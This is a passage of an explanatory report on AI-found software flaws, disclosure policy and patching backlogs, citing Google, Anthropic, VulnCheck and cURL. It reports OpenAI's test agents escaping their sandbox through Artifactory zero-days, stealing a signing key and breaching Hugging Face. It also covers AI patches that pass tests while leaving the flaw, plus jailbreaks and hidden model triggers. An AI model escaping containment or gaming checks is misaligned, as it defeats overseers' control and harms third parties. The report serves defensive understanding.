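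Public exploit code appeared later in 2026, a median of five days after the record, compared with one to two days from 2020 to 2025. Mandiant's average had fallen to five days by 2023, before AI was finding flaws in real software, so AI cannot explain most of that decline. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

Lbath and colleagues give two possible explanations for the unchanged pace in 2026. Defenders may be keeping up with more findings, or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways the catalogues capture. In either case, the laboratory results are better evidence of what could happen after a flaw is published than of what usually does.

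The argument for secrecy is much weaker when attackers are already using a flaw. Those attackers learn nothing new from publication, and their victims gain a reason to look for signs of a break-in, though other attackers may also start using the flaw. Anthropic's and Google's disclosure policies therefore shorten their deadlines to about a week in such cases.

### The exploit Google found in May 2026

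The best evidence that criminals can find zero-days with AI comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 11 May 2026. It describes several well-known criminal groups that were planning to exploit a flaw on a large scale. Their script bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems over the web. Google did not name the tool or the groups.

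Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was its own Gemini. The script contained a lot of tutorial-style explanation, a tidy textbook layout and an invented severity score. These are good signs that AI wrote the script but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

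Google's other reason is the kind of flaw. The developer's built-in assumption about whom to trust contradicted the rule that everyone must pass the second check. Like Lantern's missing permission check, such a mistake causes no crash, so ordinary automated tools tend to miss it. Language models are better at comparing what code does with what its developer seems to have intended. That makes AI discovery plausible, but human reviewers find logic mistakes too.

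Google told the vendor about the flaw privately and thinks this may have prevented the attack. If the flaw had been published early, administrators could have restricted access to the tool and changed passwords, since an attacker also needed a valid username and password. But other criminals would also have learned of the flaw, and they have access to plenty of stolen passwords. Private disclosure worked partly because Google discovered the plan before the attack started. A researcher who found the same flaw without knowing about the criminals might have thought there was no hurry.

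Google's report also describes how attackers use flaws that are already public. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known CVEs and test exploits for them. Other attackers experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 cases from a Chinese bug bounty site, which gives a model examples to follow when it examines new code. Publication can therefore help attackers long after everyone has patched the original flaw. Defenders benefit in the same way. Trail of Bits, for example, used old flaws to find new ones.

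### Hosted services, self-hosted software and open-weight models

Whether publishing a flaw in a hosted AI service helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether the operator has fixed it. Before the fix, customers can do little except remove their data, disconnect linked accounts or stop using the service, while attackers could use the details at once against every customer. Outsiders can't search the code, so they would probably take longer to rediscover the flaw than they would in open-source software. These are strong reasons to wait for the fix before publishing, with a deadline in case the operator does nothing.

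Once an operator fixes a flaw, no customer is left with an old version, so publication carries much less risk and can be very useful to other defenders. Hugging Face closed both of the flaws in its dataset processing that OpenAI's agents had exploited, then published a detailed timeline on 27 July. Elastic, a company that sells security software, matched the stages of the attack to detection rules that its customers could switch on. Other companies that process untrusted datasets may have similar flaws. Attackers could read the timeline too, but those companies now know what to check. If an operator fixes a flaw silently, it avoids embarrassment, but other companies don't get that warning.

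Self-hosted software such as Lantern is the hardest case. Anyone can run an agent on the code, so others may quickly rediscover a flaw, and releasing a patch can reveal it before every organisation has installed the fix. Keeping a flaw secret for long is risky, but so is publishing it before a patch is available.

The most defensible approach is to publish a clear advisory on the day of the patch, with a temporary workaround for anyone who cannot update at once. The two-week gap between Lantern's patch and its advisory gave careful attackers a head start over ordinary users. Withholding a finished exploit for a while still makes sense, because this slows less capable attackers, and administrators seldom need the exploit to update.

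With an open-weight model, whether publication helps attackers more depends on who the flaw endangers. Someone who wants answers the model refuses to give can download it and train it further to remove the refusals, so a published jailbreak gives them little. Publishing a prompt injection that works on the same model inside other people's applications is more dangerous. The operators of those applications may not be able to repair the model, although they can limit what their applications let it do.

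If a model file contains a hidden trigger or runs malicious code when loaded, a warning should be published very quickly. The person who planted the trigger already knows about it, and the warning can identify the file without revealing the trigger. Users can then protect themselves by deleting the file. No one can recall copies that people have already downloaded, so waiting for a patch would mostly give the file time to spread.

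### Who has the tools

Publication helps whichever side can act on it faster, which increasingly depends on who has capable AI. AI companies try to give defenders an advantage by checking who their users are, as OpenAI does through Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic does through its Cyber Verification Program. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* that approved specialists get fewer refusals, though both companies still block clearly malicious work.

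Some of the specialists Antipov describes complain that even after approval, the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group argues that it is hard to confirm a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. A filter that blocks exploits can therefore leave defenders unable to tell which suspected flaws to fix first.

During July's break-in, Hugging Face first gave the attack data to leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because the material looked like malware. The attacking models had most of their own safeguards switched off. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*.

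Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model "vetted and ready before an incident". Running it locally also keeps stolen credentials and details of unpatched flaws inside the company. According to Antipov, Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, a firm that deals in exploits, gave a similar reason for using local models to look for flaws. Axios reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. A ban would probably affect law-abiding defenders more than criminals, who could keep using copies they already had.

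Open-weight models also limit how long restrictions can work. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Across twelve security benchmarks, Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models took about eight months to match closed ones. They found no measurement of whether identity checks reduce misuse, so the checks may deter some attackers, but the number is unknown.

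Access to their own code gives defenders another advantage, one that does not depend on restricting models. CVE records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, while those from third parties rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that code owners have gained most from AI discovery so far. The advantage should be greatest for hosted AI platforms, whose owners can give an agent source code and logs that outsiders lack.

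A restricted model's head start also affects how long a flaw is worth keeping secret. Suppose only Mythos-class models can find a certain flaw, and r is 0.1 until an open-weight model catches up after 120 days and raises it to 3. The chance that someone else has found the flaw is 3% on day 120 but 41% by day 180. A company that finds thousands of flaws with a restricted model therefore has a few months in which private reporting is fairly safe. Any flaws still unreported when the open-weight model arrives become much more dangerous.

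## Whether flaws can be patched as fast as AI finds them

AI is finding flaws in open-source software much faster than maintainers are patching them. Companies that own and host their software can keep up better because they can write a patch and install it for everyone on the same day. But a patch fixes only reported flaws, and an AI agent may already be exploiting one that nobody has reported.

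### From candidate to patch

Anthropic's public dashboard gives the most detailed view of the gap. These were its counts on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 | 31% of those confirmed |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | |
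| Reported by either route | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 | 71% of reports |
| Known to be patched | 629 | 12% of reports |

Most candidates are still waiting for review. Six security firms reproduce each finding, judge how severe it is and write the report for the maintainer. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. By 2 November there were almost 9,000 more candidates but only about 400 more reviews.

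Most of the 5,087 reports skipped outside review, so they are not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed flaws. Anthropic lacks the capacity to report every flaw the firms have confirmed. The number of confirmed flaws still waiting to be reported is probably smaller than the 4,147 the table implies, because the confirmed total includes flaws that somebody else had already reported.

The patched share is low partly because many of the reports are recent. Suppose Anthropic sends 100 reports in June and 900 in September, and maintainers patch every flaw exactly 90 days after receiving the report. At the start of October, at most 10% of the reported flaws have a patch, even though the maintainers will eventually patch them all.

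Anthropic's real total of reports has also grown quickly. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* puts it at only 1,596 by early June. If all 629 patches were for flaws in those early reports, maintainers would have patched about 39% of them. Some of the patches are surely for later reports, so the share of early reports patched is probably between 12% and 39%.

Unanswered reports explain only part of the shortfall, since maintainers replied to at least 3,000 reports that still have no known patch. The figure of 629 also doesn't measure how many users have installed the fixes, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix.

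### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on flaws, has followed Anthropic's figures since April. His November review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), counts only 217 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts this at less than 0.5% of everything Anthropic's models found, although 217 of 37,966 findings is 0.57%.

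KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the count of 217 covers findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the count of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. The higher figure is the better measure of patching. Neither is very meaningful as a share of all 37,966 candidates, because maintainers can't be expected to patch flaws that nobody has told them about.

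VulnCheck also points out that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while the number of candidates grew by 11,813. Anthropic's broader count of patches rose faster. It stood at 421 when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined it in September, and had risen by 208 by November. That is still only about one new patch for every 57 new candidates.

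In another argument, VulnCheck misread the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from two to about 1,670 in the same two months, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them. Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it repeats another of Anthropic's own findings. By September, maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for VulnCheck's concern, though on a much smaller scale.

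The dashboard also leaves out flaws that Anthropic's partners find in their own products. KIberblick notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch these flaws without a dashboard entry. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. This suggests that the dashboard understates how much patching AI has made possible, though it doesn't show how long customers were exposed.

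### How many flaws attackers use

The CVE catalogue gained 93,450 entries from 1 January to 9 November 2026, or about 300 a day. VulnCheck traced 442 of them, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. It knew of attackers exploiting two of the 442. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let a stranger read a site's database.

VulnCheck treats the low rate of exploitation as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This evidence is weak because attackers may exploit more of these flaws later, some attacks go unnoticed, and quick patching may have prevented others.

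If attackers use only a few flaws, maintainers could prevent most of the harm by fixing those first. They have to rely on severity ratings to guess which ones matter, and Claude's ratings tend to be too high. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. When nearly every flaw is rated high or critical, the ratings do little to help maintainers decide what to fix first.

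### Artifactory's repeated patches

OpenAI's experience with Artifactory shows how quickly agents can move from one flaw to the next. Artifactory is a package server made by JFrog, and OpenAI ran its own copy. OpenAI's agents escaped through that server before they broke into Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents use an unknown flaw to become administrators of the server |
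| 5–6 July | OpenAI discovers the takeover, rebuilds the server and blocks the vulnerable functions |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the flaw to JFrog |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a separate unknown flaw |
| 9 July | Agents exploit an unknown flaw in how the server stores software images |
| 13 July | Agents use another unknown flaw to run code on the server and steal a signing key |
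| 27 July | JFrog announces fixes |

The agents were back on the internet less than 48 hours after the rebuilt server came online, according to OpenAI's timeline. OpenAI had dealt promptly with the flaw it knew about, but resuming the tests was still unsafe.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says OpenAI was running "a fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. If that event was the takeover OpenAI discovered on 5 July, the claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agents went on to use several more zero-days. A system patched against every known flaw can still be easy for an agent to break into.

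JFrog announced its fixes three weeks after OpenAI's first report. *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (Paganini, 2026) lists nine CVEs and gives the patched versions, 7.161.15 and 7.146.34. The flaw in how Artifactory stored software images had a separate CVE and was fixed in versions 7.161.16 and 7.146.35, according to AhnLab's *JFrog Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-66384)*.

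Another flaw followed in late August. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) lists versions before 7.161.20 and 7.146.38 as vulnerable and mentions reports that attackers were exploiting it. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 2 September. A customer who had installed July's first patch immediately would have needed at least two more updates within about six weeks.

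JFrog had already installed July's fixes for its cloud customers. Customers running their own copies had to upgrade them, and each announcement gave attackers a reason to look for customers who had not. The difference is real, although JFrog sells the cloud service and benefits from the comparison.

Patching a flaw also doesn't shut out an intruder who has already stolen keys. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left on the server, and used it to become administrators again. The owner of a server has to replace every stolen key as well as patch the flaw.

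The public records make it hard to tell how much of this work AI did. JFrog says OpenAI's models identified the zero-days, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-66014* names Amy Burnett of OpenAI as the finder, and *CVE-2026-65921* names Matthew Bryant, also of OpenAI. A count of AI discoveries based on model names in the CVE catalogue would miss both.

### One flaw in several AI products

JFrog could fix Artifactory for all its customers because it controls the code. Flaws that developers have copied from one project to another are harder to fix. In November 2025, the firm Oligo Security reported that the same unsafe code had spread across several inference servers, the programs that load a model and answer requests. The affected projects, which included some from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft, each needed their own patch.

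Suppose Lantern and four other projects contain the same copied flaw. Lantern's maintainers need 10 days to patch it, and the others need 20, 30, 45 and 90. If each project publishes its patch as soon as it is ready, attackers can learn from Lantern's patch on day 10 what to look for in the other four, and the slowest project's users are exposed for 80 days. If everyone waits for the slowest project, Lantern's users go 80 days without a patch that is already finished. As a compromise, the four finished patches could be published on day 45, which would leave the fifth project's users exposed for another 45 days.

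Waiting is safer if attackers are unlikely to connect one project's patch with another project's code, but AI makes that connection easy to find. When the cURL project announces new flaws in its data-transfer program, researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026). Daniel Stenberg leads the project and sees the results firsthand. Attackers can run the same searches on other projects without telling anyone.

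A flaw is also harder to keep secret when more teams have to know about it. Suppose each team has a 3% chance of revealing the flaw early, perhaps by publishing a code change that makes it obvious. With five teams, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. With thirty teams, it is about 60%. A finder could reduce the risk by warning only the largest projects, but users of the other projects would remain exposed, with no one working on a patch for them.

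A short shared deadline therefore makes more sense when a flaw affects thirty projects than when it affects only one, even though some of the thirty will probably miss the deadline.

### False reports and trivial ones

Maintainers used to complain mainly that AI-written reports were wrong. In September 2025, cURL received three or four security reports a week, and most did not describe a real security problem (Stenberg 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Seven experienced maintainers assessed the reports, and each one could take from hours to days.

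By October 2026 the reports were better, but there were far more of them. cURL received about ten new reports a day for several days that month (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects the word "slop" for them because they are "typically accurate and correct", though much too long. He argues that the project cannot ignore them, since some describe real vulnerabilities.

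The best data on their quality comes from a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent to cURL on 5 November, after the project had signed up for the service. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
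| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last report proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability the report described. Earlier in 2026, only about 43% of the vulnerability reports cURL received turned out to be ordinary bugs.

The 11% success rate and Anthropic's 94% measure different things. Anthropic's rate includes real flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could hardly ever reach the code. By a similarly generous standard, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem. The cURL maintainers had also recently become stricter about what they call a vulnerability. The 11% is the more useful figure for a maintainer deciding whether to sign up for such reports.

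Anthropic had rated one of the 45 reports medium and the rest low. The cURL maintainers lowered the medium one to low and decided that 40 of the reports were not vulnerabilities. They had to assess every report to find this out, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November. Stenberg wrote that cURL might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is intended for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

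Minor reports can delay work on serious ones. Suppose Lantern's maintainers receive ten reports a day and can assess six. After 30 days, 120 reports are waiting. If the maintainers assess them in the order they arrive, a new report waits 20 days, even if it describes a flaw that lets a stranger take over the server. If the senders had withheld the five least useful reports each day, the maintainers could have assessed the other five the day they arrived.

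cURL has managed to avoid the worst of this. In October it received a report of a serious flaw, only its third rated high since 2021, and brought its next release forward by a few weeks. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the release would fix that flaw and 21 less serious ones.

Since 26 October the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people can help assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. He says the volume of reports was the only reason for the change.

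### Patches written by AI

If AI could write reliable patches, maintainers would have much less to do, but so far its patches are useful drafts. Some of the patches in Anthropic's batch for cURL were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix.

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this more systematically in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. The models had one attempt in some runs, could revise the patch after automated checks in others, and could explore freely in others. The researchers also varied how much correct information the models received.

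A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Some patches also changed the program's behaviour in subtle ways.

The six difficult flaws that Mierczuk and colleagues chose are too few to show how well AI would patch ordinary ones, and stronger models have come out since. The automated systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge patched most of the planted flaws they found. The two results may be compatible, because many flaws are simpler than those six. The Mierczuk study is still a good reason not to accept a patch just because it passes the tests.

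Someone therefore has to review AI-written patches, and the people best able to do it are often maintainers who are already overloaded. At cURL, the number of code changes written with AI has risen steeply, and Stenberg suspects that some contributors do not understand the changes they submit. In October the project limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

### Slower reports, more help and automatic updates

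One remedy is to send reports more slowly. Anthropic considers how severe a flaw is and how many reports the maintainer already has. This protects maintainers from a flood of reports but moves the backlog to Anthropic. It still helps if Anthropic uses the time to remove duplicates and sends the most serious reports first. The danger is that somebody else finds the flaw in the meantime. In one case, the security firm AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL and provided a fix well before Anthropic reported it, according to Garrity.

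More checking before a report goes out also seems to help. KIberblick uses AI to search for flaws and checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. That is far above Anthropic's 12%, but the programme is tiny and reported these figures itself. It may also have chosen projects that respond quickly.

Money helps if it pays for the work that projects lack people to do. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that the support comes as credits for using AI. These can help a project check reports and draft patches, but they don't give volunteers more free time. Stenberg complains that cURL has too few people to deal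 with reports at this pace.

The most encouraging results come when those who find flaws also supply skilled people to help fix them. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, engineers from Trail of Bits check findings, write patches and tests, and adapt to how each project works. In June, even this well-staffed programme was finding problems faster than it fixed them.

AISLE has worked with cURL in a similar way for about a year. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits it with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in the program. AISLE's employees have also written dozens of changes to cURL's code. Stenberg describes the experience as entirely positive, which suggests that maintainers object less to AI than to reports that leave all the remaining work to them. Mythos found only one flaw in cURL, and AISLE's results make it unlikely that this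 was because there were few left to find.

None of this helps users who do not install the patches. Automatic updates can protect these users, as JFrog's cloud service shows, but many organisations avoid them for important systems because a bad update can stop the system working. AI-written patches that subtly change a program's behaviour would give those organisations another reason for caution. Automatic updates are easier to justify for a small program like Lantern, since the university laboratory that has forgotten it runs Lantern will never install a patch by hand.
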